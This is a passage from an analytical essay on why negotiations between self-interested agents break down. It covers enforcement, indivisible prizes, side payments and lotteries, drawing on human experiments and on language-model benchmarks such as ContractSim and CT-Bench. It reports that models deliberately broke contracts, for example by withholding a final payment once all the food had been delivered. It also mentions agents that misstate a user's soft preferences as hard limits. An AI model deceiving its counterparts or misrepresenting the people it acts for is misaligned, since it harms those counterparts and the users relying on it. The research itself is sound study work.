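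Penalties can also discourage agents from signing contracts. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a 200-round simulated marketplace. With no mechanism, the agents completed 12,563 trades. When they could sign contracts with penalties for breach, they completed 2,717, because they saw the penalty clause as a risk and each contract gave them more points at which to refuse. They still broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, or 21.3%. The version with a mediator, which guaranteed that both sides would perform, did best. An experimenter who had tested enforcement only with penalties would have seen trade collapse and might have ruled out a commitment problem.

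### Refused deals and broken deals

In the earlier example, the buyer has to pay 60 points before the seller writes the report. If nothing enforces the deal and the buyer thinks the seller will deliver with probability *q*, paying gains it 40 points with probability *q* and loses it 60 otherwise, so it should pay only if *q* is above 0.6. A wary buyer refuses, and the negotiation breaks down. A trusting buyer signs and pays, and the seller keeps the money without delivering. The same commitment problem causes both failures, but only the refusal counts as a breakdown.

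An experimenter who looks only at agreements will miss the cheating. The invented numbers below give the outcomes of 100 negotiations between wary agents and 100 between trusting ones.

| | Refused | Signed and kept | Signed and broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary agents, enforcement off | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Wary agents, enforcement on | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Trusting agents, enforcement off | 5 | 40 | 55 |
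| Trusting agents, enforcement on | 5 | 95 | 0 |

Enforcement raises the wary agents' agreement rate from 20% to 90%. The trusting agents sign 95% of the time with or without it, but enforcement raises their number of completed deals from 40 to 95. Agreement could even fall while completed deals rise, because a seller that signed only to cheat has no reason to sign once it can't. The experimenter should therefore record agreement and compliance separately, and judge the effect of enforcement by comparing completed deals.

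Compliance also needs its own measurement, over several games and rounds, because it varies so much between them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often language models broke their stated commitments in ten-round games against copies of themselves. Llama broke 98.6% of its commitments in one game and 10.1% in another. In a game about contributing to a common fund, GPT agents broke 97% in the first round and 5% in the last.

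Sajja and colleagues measured agreement and compliance for the same three models. In their ContractSim simulation, a customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over 11 weeks with nothing to enforce it. The customer pays in six of the weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients, cooks and delivers in the other five. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, food spoils and orders arrive short, and only the caterer can see this.

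Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations (98.1%), but this rate doesn't measure whether they would keep their agreements. To test compliance, the researchers generated 180 contracts and gave each to the models to carry out, so the results don't depend on how well a model had negotiated. The partner was a program that kept to the contract for as long as the model did. The table shows how often each model was the first to break the contract.

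| Model | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically made its payments until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last one. By then the caterer had no food left to withhold in response. GPT-5.6 Sol's average payoff was 366, compared with 344 for a program that paid what it owed. A buyer who pays last has the same incentive to cheat as a seller who works last, and penalties or escrow accounts are most needed to bind whichever party moves last.

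The models protected themselves more readily than they kept their promises. When the partner was a program that never did its part, they stopped doing theirs in at least 89.5% of the games where this arose. Claude Opus 5 was slow to stop when it played a caterer, and lost an average of 19.6 before it did. An agent that expects to be cheated should refuse to sign if it can. The models almost always signed, so measuring only breakdowns would have hidden the commitment problem.

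### Unwilling or unable to comply

An agent may break a contract because it gains by cheating or because it can't do what it promised. Enforcement prevents only deliberate breaches. If a caterer runs out of tomatoes through bad planning, a penalty costs it money but doesn't get the soup made.

ContractSim varied how easy each contract was to satisfy, measured as the chance that a competent caterer who tried to comply would succeed. In the versions with random prices and losses, models broke contracts at roughly the same rate as this chance rose from 55% to 95%. If difficulty had caused most of the breaches, they should have become much rarer. The comparison program, which faced the same contracts and the same bad luck, was the first to break one in only 2.8% of games as a caterer and never as a customer.

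The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' private reasoning at the moment of each breach. It classified 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate and the rest as misreadings of the contract. The high share of deliberate breaches is plausible because a customer only has to pay money it already has. For caterers, it classified 55.6% of breaches as deliberate and attributed 35.6% to poor planning. It labeled 89.3% of Claude Opus 5's breaches as a caterer deliberate, but attributed 65.5% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's to poor planning. These labels come from one model in a single pass, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning to classify.

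An effective penalty should therefore eliminate nearly all breaches by customers. Among caterers, it should eliminate most breaches by Claude Opus 5 but leave most of those by Gemini 3.6 Flash. Nobody has run ContractSim with such a penalty. Any breaches that remained under one would point to incompetence.

Sajja and colleagues did try adding instructions. They told the models either not to break the contract unless the other side did so first, or that the game was repeated and a breach might lose them future contracts. The models then broke contracts in only 2.8% to 13.1% of games. Since they could comply when told to, this is further evidence that most of the original breaches were a choice. But with both additions, the customers' payoffs fell towards those of the compliant program, and the caterers' payoffs fell well below them.

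These instructions aren't enforcement, although Sajja and colleagues call the one about repeated play an institutional incentive. The game did not repeat, and a model that ignored the warning would have lost nothing. An instruction to one agent also gives its partner no reason to trust that agent, because the partner can't see the instruction and the agent's owner could delete it. A real penalty that both sides know about would deter the seller and reassure the buyer. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing models, also describes enforcement in a sentence, for example by stating that the other party has signed a binding covenant with "enforceable liquidated damages provisions". Results from such prompts depend on whether the model believes what the prompt states.

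An agent could also bind itself. Sajja and colleagues prove that if a partner can foresee whether an agent will cheat, and would rather have no deal than be cheated, the agent does best by committing to honesty and sticking to it, because otherwise it gets no contracts. The argument works only for large breaches. If the customer withholds a small final payment, the caterer may still be better off than with no contract, and so would sign even if it foresaw the breach.

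### Programmed contracts in a board game

ContractSim includes breaches but no enforcement. CT-Bench, a board game by Wyse and colleagues, compares agents with and without enforcement. Two copies of the same model start in one corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. A player uses a red chip to enter a red square and a blue chip to enter a blue one. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each has two green chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

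In the main version, players trade promises. For example, one agrees to cover the other's next blue square in return for help with a red one, but it can refuse when the time comes. On 20 of the 80 boards, either player can finish alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other, and on the remaining 40, only one player needs help.

Six models from 2025 played every board. Without contracts, they broke 32% of their promises on average, including promises they couldn't keep because they had run out of chips. In the versions with contracts, the players first talk for up to eight turns about which squares each will pay for. A separate model then turns the deal into a list of squares and payers, which both players have to approve. During the game, a program moves the chips, and a player that owes a chip it doesn't have scores zero. Another version has no list, and a judge model instead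 rereads the conversation at each move and decides whether the deal covers that move.

On the boards where each player needs the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the programmed contract and 46% with the natural-language one. Enforcement helped or hurt depending on the form of the contract. The judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, and the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, so neither explains the difference. But agents with a natural-language contract proposed fewer than half as many further promises as those with a programmed one, 1.4 per game compared with 3.0. They also cited the contract in 94% of their refusals to trade, compared with 74% under the programmed version. They seem to have treated an incomplete contract as if it were complete.

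Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which players swap chips on the spot, so there is no promise to break. On the boards where each player needs the other, pairs in that version earned 93% of the maximum joint score without any contract. Pairs trading promises without one can't have come close, because in 39% of their games at least one player scored nothing. The models could evidently find good trades when both sides delivered at once, which suggests that the failures without a contract came from a commitment problem.

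The results for individual models fit less well. If promise-breaking were the only obstacle, the models that broke the most promises should have gained the most from the programmed contract. The table covers all 80 boards.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Both finish, no contract | Both finish, programmed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% |
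| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% |

Llama Scout broke about half its promises and gained nothing from enforcement, while GPT-4.1 broke under a quarter and gained 33 points. One possible reason is that the contract versions added enforcement but also made the players plan their routes together before the first move. Some of the gain may come from the planning. An experimenter could check by giving the players the same conversation and the same approved list of squares, but leaving them free to depart from the list.

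The figures are also rough. Five of the six models played each board once in each version, so on the 20 boards where both players need help, one game changes a model's rate by five percentage points. Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times per board. The averages across the six models are less noisy than any one model's result. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may plan better and break promises for different reasons.

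On the 40 boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, the programmed contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Enforcement makes players keep their promises, but it doesn't give the stronger player a reason to make any. The weaker player may have to give it points in return, which another contract in CT-Bench allows.

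### Contracts with gaps

Every contract the agents wrote in these experiments could be incomplete. Sajja and colleagues describe two kinds of incomplete contract. One doesn't determine what the parties should do, and the other demands something that turns out to be impossible. Either kind can make switching on enforcement look useless even when a commitment problem caused the bargaining failure.

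Suppose the buyer and seller of the report agree on a delivery date and a penalty of 45 for missing it, but don't define what counts as a report. The seller can then send one careless page that costs it 2 points to write, saving 38 points and avoiding the penalty. A buyer who expects this will refuse to pay in advance, just as it did without enforcement. The deal still fails because the seller can't commit to a careful report, but an experimenter who sees a breakdown with enforcement on may mistakenly conclude that commitment wasn't the obstacle.

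The contracts in CT-Bench had a gap of this kind. They covered an average of 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed a total of four from each other. For the remaining squares, the players had to rely on promises that either could break. Some of the 21% of games that failed under the programmed contract may therefore have failed for the same reason as the games without a contract.

A contract that demands too much causes the opposite problem. Suppose the cost of writing the report might rise from 40 to 130 after the buyer has paid. Only a penalty above 130 would guarantee delivery, but forcing the seller to spend 130 on something worth 100 would waste 30 points. Both sides could do better with a clause that let the seller cancel and compensate the buyer. Without one, a seller that foresees the risk may refuse to sign, in which case turning enforcement on will have caused the breakdown.

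Agents in ContractSim could often have avoided this. The simulation allows clauses that let a caterer substitute one dish for another, make up a shortfall the following week or accept a lower payment. Where prices and losses were random, contracts with such clauses could give both sides more at the same level of reliability. The models seldom included them unless the prompt advised it, and even then their contracts were hardly more likely to succeed. Only 77.4% of the contracts they negotiated gave a competent caterer a 95% chance of complying, so strict penalties would have punished some honest caterers for bad luck.

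Enforcing a bad deal can be worse than leaving it unenforced. In ContractSim, 15.1% of the negotiated deals left at least one side worse off than no deal, and in one of the two riskiest versions only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that benefited both models on average. An agent that can break such a contract can limit its loss. If the program enforces the terms, more deals will be completed, but some of them will leave an agent worse off than if it had made no deal.

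Deals may fail because the agents can't commit or because they write bad contracts. To tell these apart, the experimenter can add a condition with the same payoffs in which the program offers a complete contract, covering every situation the game allows. If deals fail without enforcement and under the agents' own contracts but succeed under the complete one, the agents have a commitment problem and can't write a contract that solves it. If deals also succeed under the agents' own contracts, the agents needed only enforcement. Deals that fail in all three conditions must have some other obstacle.

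A complete contract is easy to write for a game like Quek's, where the only term is the division of the points, and manageable on a board with 16 squares. For the catering contract, a complete version would need an entry for every combination of prices, spoilage and missing deliveries over five weeks of cooking. A mediator that both sides trust could instead decide what to order, deliver and pay as events unfold. The experimenter would then have to make sure the mediator plans better than the agents, or the mediator's mistakes would look like a problem that enforcement can't solve.

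## What do side payments and lotteries show?

A program can enforce a deal between two agents only if there is one both would sign. If the prize can't be divided, there may be no such deal. Suppose A and B each value the whole prize at 100 and any part of it at 0. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning and loses 20 either way, so each expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. If A gets the prize without a fight, B gets 0, so B would rather fight. Likewise, A would rather fight than let B have the prize.

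Two devices let the agents settle without fighting when they cannot split the prize. In a fair lottery, each side has an even chance of getting the prize without the cost of a fight, so each has an expected payoff of 50. With a side payment, A takes the prize and pays B between 30 and 70. If A pays 40, A ends with 60 and B with 40, and both do better than by fighting. To turn on the divisibility switch, the experimenter offers the agents one of these devices or replaces the prize with one they can split.

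### The loser of a lottery can still fight

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that an indivisible prize is never enough by itself to explain a war. A war over such a prize is a lottery that also destroys some of the prize's value. If A wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a fraction *d* of that value, A expects *p*(1 − *d*) and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). A peaceful draw with the same odds gives them expected shares of *p* and 1 − *p*, which are larger for both. Powell compares this to two companies in a contract dispute. They will prefer arbitration to a lawsuit if their chances are about the same in both, because arbitration costs less.

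A lottery doesn't help, however, if the loser can still fight. In the example, the loser of the draw has 0 and can expect 30 from a fight, so it fights, which cuts the winner's expected payoff from 100 to 30. Both sides can foresee this, so an unenforced draw is worth no more to them than an immediate fight. Powell concludes that the obstacle is the inability to commit, and that there are two rationalist explanations for war instead of three.

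A payment has the same weakness if A hands over all the money at once. B can take the 40 and then fight for the prize, which leaves B with 70 on average and A with −10. A will therefore refuse to pay. The table shows what each side can expect if both are rational and care only about their own points.

| What the agents can do with the prize | Enforcement off | Enforcement on |
|---|---|---|
| Give it whole to one side | 30 each, by fighting | 30 each, by fighting |
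| Draw lots for it | 30 each, by fighting | 50 each |
| Sell it for 40, paid at once | 30 each, by fighting | 60 for the buyer, 40 for the other side |
| Split it in half | 50 each | 50 each |

The experimenter therefore has to test the divisibility switch with enforcement both on and off. If a lottery fails to prevent fights when nothing enforces the result, indivisibility could still be the cause, because the loser had no reason to accept the result. The indivisibility column in the eight-cell table is based on the assumption that the divisibility switch works on its own. If the switch is a lottery, breakdowns should disappear only in the two cells where enforcement is also on.

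Enforcement alone may also be enough if the program carries out anything the agents write. They could invent their own lottery, for example by giving A the prize if the last digit of tomorrow's closing share price is even. All of the improvement would then appear to come from enforcement, as if the agents had only a commitment problem. If the program accepts only a fixed list of terms, such as "A gets the prize", the agents need both switches. The experimenter has to decide which kind of program to use before running the cells.

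### Paying a little at a time

Some payments hold without enforcement. Suppose the prize earns its holder 10 points a round and the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, so the prize is still worth 100 on average. A holds the prize and pays B 4 points a round. After any payment, the remaining rounds are worth 90, and a fight over them would give each side 0.5 × 90 − 20 = 25. Peace is worth 36 to B and 54 to A, so B has no reason to attack and A has no reason to stop paying.

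This arrangement can fail if the balance of power changes quickly. Powell shows that peace breaks down when one side's power grows between two rounds by more than the total that both would save by not fighting. Suppose A is about to go from a 50% to a 95% chance of winning. From the next round on, A could get 75 by fighting, so it can credibly promise B at most 25, which is worth 22.5 now because the game may end. Adding all 10 points from the current round gives B 32.5, more than the 30 it expects from fighting at once. If A's chance is about to rise to 99%, B's total is only 28.9, so B fights.

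Offering payments by instalment thus adds some enforcement along with divisibility, because each side can punish the other by fighting. To test divisibility alone, an experimenter can replace the prize with one of the same value that the agents can split. In the table, this is the only change that works equally well with and without enforcement.

### Is indivisibility still a separate cause?

That row also suggests a reply to Powell. The agents would reach a stable deal without enforcement if they could split the prize, and with enforcement they could draw lots for it instead. They fight only when they have neither option, so the fight depends on indivisibility as much as on the lack of commitment. If either remedy alone prevents every fight, the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Indivisibility therefore still matters, even though Powell has shown that a better deal than fighting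 exists when the prize is indivisible.

Fearon accepts that indivisibility can in principle explain war but doubts that it matters much, partly because rulers often made territory divisible when they wanted to. Princes bought, sold and partitioned land, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Nationalism later made such trades harder for leaders to defend at home.

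Other scholars trace the obstacle to how people see the prize. In Powell's summary, Hassner argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Goddard that territory can come to seem indivisible because of how rivals justify their claims while they bargain. *Territorial Gains and Losses*, a dissertation with case studies of Israel and Palestine, Taiwan and Ireland, connects the problem to the fear of loss. In its survey experiment, participants led to think in terms of losses were less willing to compromise.

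Powell accepts that states may bargain harder over some issues than others but denies that this explains war. His argument includes only who ends up with the prize and what each side loses by fighting. Someone who finds it degrading to draw lots for a holy site values the lottery at less than 50, and possibly at less than the 30 from fighting. If they value it at less than 30, no lottery suits both sides, with or without enforcement. The bargaining failure then comes from a preference about how to settle the dispute, which a language-model agent could get from its instructions or training.

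The three-part list remains in use. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) presents indivisible goods as a cause of war, alongside shifting power and uncertainty about the costs of war. Keeping indivisibility on the list is useful to people who build or run AI agents because the remedies differ. A company told only that its agents have a commitment problem might buy an escrow service, which won't help if the agents can't make payments or draw lots.

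### What the two devices assume

Side payments can work only if the payer has enough money and both sides value it. In the example, A needs at least 30 points to buy the prize, so an agent with a budget of 10 can't settle this way. An agent told to win the prize, but told nothing about points, may not care about an offer of 40 points. Before concluding that side payments don't work, the experimenter should check that the agent will trade points for the prize, and the prize for points, in a simple choice with no opponent.

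Both devices depend on the two sides roughly agreeing about who would win a fight. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, each expects 60 from fighting, after costs. No payment can leave both with more than 60 out of 100, and no lottery can give both more than a 60% chance. Powell's argument assumes complete information and so excludes this case. If an enforced lottery fails because both sides are overconfident, the cause is an information problem.

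The lottery's odds also have to reflect each side's chance of winning a fight. If A really would win 80% of the time, it expects 60 from a fight and B expects 0. A will refuse a fair coin flip, which gives it only 50, but both would gain from a draw that gives A between a 60% and a 100% chance. An experimenter who offers only a fair coin flip could therefore see breakdowns between unequal agents that a weighted draw would have prevented.

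When both sides like risk, an enforced lottery can prevent a fight that no payment can. Suppose A and B each think an even chance of 100 or nothing is as good as a certain 75. A fight is the same gamble, except that each side also loses 20 for certain, so it is worth about 55 to each. No payment works, because the side that gives up the prize wants at least 55, which leaves the other at most 45, less than it expects from fighting. An enforced lottery is worth 75 to each, so both prefer it to fighting. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out that the argument for lotteries covers sides that like risk. If enforced lotteries prevent fights and enforced payments don't, a taste for gambling is one possible reason.

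This only works because the alternative to the lottery is another gamble. In many bargaining experiments, an agent that walks away gets a fixed amount. If that amount were 30 for each side, a cautious agent that values the coin flip at only 25 would be right to refuse the flip, though the range of acceptable payments would still run from 30 to 70.

Finally, both sides have to trust the draw. If one agent announces in a chat that the coin landed on heads, the other has no reason to believe it. The experimenter's program can make the draw, or the agents can make it together. Each agent submits 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice, and A wins if the numbers match. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't improve its odds.

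### What people did with coin flips and payments

*Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 198 students competed in pairs for an indivisible prize of 100 francs, the laboratory's currency. In a fight, each player spent money, and their chance of winning was their share of the total spending. In theory, each should spend 25 and expect to gain 25. Before fighting, a pair could see the result of a fair coin flip and agree to follow it, but either player could refuse and start the contest. The loser of the flip should always refuse, since accepting gives them 0.

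Many losers accepted anyway. The table covers rounds 5 to 29 of 30 because the researchers excluded the unsettled early rounds and the last one.

| How pairs got the coin flip | Pairs that saw it | Losers who accepted the result | Pairs that avoided a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| If both chose it, for free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| If both chose it, for 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

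Losers accepted the result more often if both players had paid to see the flip. Kimbrough and colleagues think the best explanation is that paying signals a willingness to cooperate. But the fee deterred most pairs from using the lottery, so more pairs fought overall. An experimenter who looked only at pairs that used the lottery would think the fee had helped.

The same two players stayed together for all 30 rounds, so a player who accepted a loss in one round could hope that the partner would do the same later. Over many rounds, a series of coin flips is much like taking turns. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a stranger would honour a single coin flip. It also had no condition in which the result of the flip was binding, so it can't show how much enforcement would have added.

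Counting fights also missed some of the cooperation. In the condition with the fee, five pairs never used the coin flip and fought in all of these rounds, but spent so little that together they earned more than 90 francs a round. That was more than they could have earned by paying for the flip and following it every time. When the agents choose how hard to fight, the experimenter should measure how much they waste as well as how often they fight.

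*Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) came closer to testing the divisibility switch with enforcement on and off. In the same kind of contest, 104 students competed for a prize of 60, each facing a new random opponent in each of 30 rounds. In two of the three conditions, one player could first offer the other money to stay out. The payment was binding in one of these, so accepting it ruled out a fight, and non-binding in the other, so the recipient could take the money and fight anyway.

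| Condition | Pairs that avoided a fight | Average joint earnings, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0%, by design | 1.4 |
| Non-binding payments | 14% | 18.7 |
| Binding payments | 68% | 42.8 |

As Powell's argument predicts, payments prevented most fights with enforcement but few without it. The experiment didn't test enforcement without payments, so it can't show what a rule against fighting would have done by itself. Non-binding payments still raised earnings compared with the condition without payments. Lower spending by players who still fought accounted for 61% of the gain, and avoided fights accounted for the other 39%.

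With binding payments, players refused 32.5% of offers, although nobody had private information about the prize or the rules. In theory, they should have accepted anything above 15, the amount a rational player expects from the contest. The average refused offer was 23.3. Players also overspent in the contests, which made fighting worse than theory predicts, and those who fought in this condition earned only 3.5 on average. Players accepted 17% of offers between 0 and 20, 69% of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some players enjoyed winning and others resented unequal offers, but their data can't separate these motives.

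### Trading several indivisible items

Agents often bargain over several items at once, such as licences, delivery slots or machines. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) worked out which allocations self-interested software agents can reach in this case. Each agent holds some indivisible items and attaches a value to every possible bundle. When agents can pay each other, each accepts only deals that leave it better off.

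If the agents can pay each other, they can make a deal profitable for everyone involved exactly when it raises the total value of what they all hold. When the total rises, the winners can compensate the losers and still have a gain to share, but payments alone can't raise the total. So as long as an allocation with a higher total value exists, some profitable deal leads to it. Endriss and colleagues conclude that any sequence of such deals ends at the allocation with the highest total value. The same reasoning applies to the prize of 100, since a fight leaves A and B with a total of 60 and a peaceful transfer leaves them with 100.

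Without money, the agents may stop trading earlier. Suppose one agent owns an item that it values at 4 and another agent values it at 7. With money, the second could buy it for 5.5, but without money the first has no reason to give it up. Endriss and colleagues prove only that deals without money end at a Pareto optimal allocation, and even this requires agents to be willing to help others when they lose nothing by it. With payments off, the failure to transfer this item isn't strictly a breakdown, but an experimenter would still see total value rise when payments are turned on.

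The rules about what agents may offer also matter. Suppose agent 1 holds two items that it values at 2 and 3 separately and 7 together, and agent 2 values either item at 3 and both at 8. Selling both for 7.5 benefits both agents. But selling only the first item lowers the total value from 7 to 6, and selling only the second lowers it to 5, so no payment can make either sale benefit both agents. If the software lets agents trade only one item at a time, they won't reach the sale of both items, even with money available.

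Endriss and colleagues show that for any deal that isn't just two unrelated deals combined, there are values that make it the only route to the best allocation. Trading one item at a time is enough if a bundle is always worth the sum of its items' values, so an experimenter who wants simple offers should choose values of that kind. Otherwise the agents must be able to offer whole bundles, or the experimenter may blame them for a limit in the software.

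These results assume that every agent has as much money as it needs and that no agent misses a good deal by hiding how much it wants an item. Endriss and colleagues also treat a deal as complete once the items and money have changed hands. In the example with the prize of 100, B can still attack after the sale, so their guarantee holds only if enforcement prevents the attack.

### What language models have done

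There is very little evidence from language models. The closest test uses one type of contract in CT-Bench, the board game in which players need each other's chips to reach a goal. Before the first move, Wyse and colleagues let the players agree that a player who reached the goal would give the other up to 20 points, and a program carried out the transfer.

On the unequal boards, where only one player can finish alone, the stronger player loses 5 points by giving away a chip. The weaker player can earn at least 20 with that chip and nothing without it, so a payment of 10 for the chip would benefit both. The stronger player is paid only if the weaker one finishes, so it has a reason to hand over the chip even though the contract doesn't require it to.

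On 39% of the unequal boards, the agreed contract gave points to only one player. The figure was 74% for the two Qwen models. A one-way payment is what we should expect if the weaker player is buying help, though Wyse and colleagues treat these contracts as highly unequal. The 39% counts payments in either direction, so it doesn't show how often the weaker player paid the stronger one. When stronger players made take-it-or-leave-it offers, the contracts promised them an average of 7.4 points more than they had to give, so at least some payments went in the expected direction.

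CT-Bench shows that language models can agree on side payments, but not that such payments prevent breakdowns over an indivisible prize. It has no such prize and no lottery, and its players could also help each other without the contract.

No published experiment found as of early December 2026 has asked language-model agents to draw lots for an indivisible prize, or let them take a payment and then decide whether to fight. Kimbrough and Sheremeta's comparison of 14% with 68% has no known counterpart for AI agents. Some models might cooperate even less than the students did when payments don't bind. In the catering simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol usually withheld its last payment once it had all the food, and an agent that does this might also accept 40 points and then attack.

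The test would need only 800 negotiations, with 100 runs for each of eight conditions (the table's four rows for the prize of 100, each with enforcement on and off). The row in which the agents can split the prize in half serves as a check on the others. If a model often fights there, when it could keep 50 without any enforcement, indivisibility alone can't explain its fights in the other rows.

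## What does a breakdown mean if it survives all three switches?

Some negotiations will still fail even when two agents know each other's values, their agreements are enforced and they can split the prize. Quek's students fought in 17% of pairings with both information and enforcement switched on, although they could split the prize into whole points. Fearon's three obstacles can't explain these breakdowns. The cause must be the agents, the demands they bring or the rules of the talks, and each calls for a different remedy. Practice might help an agent that misjudges offers, but it wouldn't help one that wants the other side to lose.

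### What the residual can contain

Suppose A and B are again dividing a prize of 100 and A would win a fight 60% of the time, but this time each side loses 20 by fighting. A expects 40 from fighting and B expects 20, so both gain from any split that gives A between 40 and 80. A proposes 60 for itself and 40 for B. B refuses, the talks end and they fight. All three switches were on, so B knew A's position, could rely on the deal and could have proposed any other split.

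B may have failed to recognise a good deal. It may have misjudged what a fight was worth to it, or misread who would get the 60. When a deal has many terms, the agents may also never find a combination that suits both.

Or B may have known that 40 was better than 20 and refused anyway. Language models often fail to act on what they know. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work together, found that agents told each other their plans but then struggled to keep their commitments or anticipate what their partners would do.

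The two sides may also have had different ideas of fairness. Avoiding a fight saves them 40 points, and sharing that saving equally gives 60–40, while sharing the whole prize equally gives 50–50. Either split leaves both sides better off than fighting, but if A insists on the first and B on the second, they won't agree. Firm demands can have the same effect when nobody cares about fairness. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate for a user, has a label for agents that present the user's soft preference as an absolute limit. If agents on both sides do this, their demands can become incompatible even though neither user would have insisted on them.

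The agents may have run out of time. If A opens by demanding 80, B opens by offering 40, and each then moves 5 points per message, they meet at 60 on their fifth messages. With a limit of four messages each, they end 10 points apart.

Finally, B may want A to lose. Refusing 60–40 costs each of them 20 points, so spite explains the refusal only if B values taking a point from A more than keeping a point of its own.

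No switch removes any of these causes, so the last column of the eight-cell table includes breakdowns from all of them. The residual rate therefore combines every cause the experiment left in place, and negotiations in the same cell may have failed for different reasons.

Reading the conversations can settle some of this. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* has a separate label for an agent that gets the terms or status of an offer wrong, and a reader can check such mistakes against the log. Motives are harder to check. The labelling guide in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* gives an example of threatening language in which one agent says it will take all of a resource, which would cancel both sides' results, unless the other leaves it the stone. The agent might say this because it wants its partner to lose or because it only wants the stone.

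### Dividing a shortfall into inference, uncertainty and control

*TERMS-Bench*, the haggling test by Zhang and colleagues, locates an agent's weakness by giving it more and more help. They tested 13 language models in the same 1,800 episodes of up to ten rounds each. Only two-thirds of the episodes had a price that suited both sides.

The counterpart is the rule-following program described earlier, whose hidden traits are its reservation value, its urgency and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The program makes the decisions, and a language model only puts them into words. Suppose a neutral seller won't go below 50, last asked for 80 and has an urgency of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent hasn't just made a concession, the seller gives up 26% of the 30 points between its last price and its limit, so its next price is about 72, plus some random noise. The program comes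 in six versions, including a noisy one and one that bargains hard, which differ in how strongly they react to the agent's offers and in how much their wording reveals.

Because the evaluators know all of these rules, they can compare average earnings in four conditions:

- The plain agent sees only prices and messages.
- The agent with probabilities also receives, in every round, the correct odds for each hidden trait given what has happened so far.
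- The informed agent learns the actual traits.
- In place of the agent, a program that knows the counterpart's rules works out the best move from the same odds.

Let *U* stand for average earnings. The plain agent's shortfall from the computed optimum then splits into three parts:

*U*<sub>optimum</sub> − *U*<sub>plain</sub> = (*U*<sub>odds</sub> − *U*<sub>plain</sub>) + (*U*<sub>informed</sub> − *U*<sub>odds</sub>) + (*U*<sub>optimum</sub> − *U*<sub>informed</sub>)

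The first bracket is the inference part, the agent's gain from being given the correct odds instead of estimating them itself. The second is the uncertainty part, the further gain from knowing the actual traits instead of their odds. The last is the control part, the shortfall that remains when the agent knows the traits and still plays worse than the program. If the four averages were 12, 13, 16 and 20, the shortfall of 8 would be 1 point of inference, 3 of uncertainty and 4 of control.

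Zhang and colleagues single out four models. The shares add up to 100%, so where they state only two, the third follows.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, has the failures that look most like a residual. It reached agreement in only 52.2% of the episodes where a deal was possible, while the other 12 models did so in 95.1% to 99.9%. A crude program that gave up 1% of its remaining room with each offer reached agreement in 92.2%. Telling GPT-4o-mini everything about its counterpart closed only about 2% of its shortfall. In a related test, it played a merchant with costs to cover, walked away from 66% of the scenarios, and lost money on about a third of the deals it closed. Spite might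 explain the refusals but not the losses, so incompetence is the better explanation.

The stronger models rarely broke down, and their main weakness was a lack of knowledge. But accurate beliefs didn't guarantee good results. Of the 13 models, Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its counterpart but ranked ninth in the share of the available gain it captured. Every model also did slightly worse against counterparts whose wording gave honest clues to their stance than against those whose wording gave none. Zhang and colleagues think friendly wording led the models to concede too much.

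A negative share means that a step that should have helped did the opposite. GPT-4o-mini earned slightly less with the correct odds than without them, perhaps because it couldn't use them and the extra text distracted it. Claude Opus 4.7's negative control share means that it beat the computed optimum once it knew the traits. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the approximations in their program, which treats prices and traits as a coarse grid. A simpler reason is that the program works from the odds, so an agent that has learned the actual traits has information the program lacks, which makes the control share too flattering. Grok 4.20's zero means that, knowing the traits, it did about as well as the best player without that knowledge, which is still short of perfect play.

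The formula divides lost earnings, not breakdowns. An experimenter could split breakdown rates in the same way, although among these models only GPT-4o-mini failed often enough for the result to mean much. The control share also includes losses by any agent that could have done better, whatever the reason. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent only one limit, its reservation value, and left the rest of its behaviour to emerge. An agent that preferred to split the gain evenly would therefore have a large control share, as would one that couldn't do the arithmetic.

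### Knowing what the other side wants

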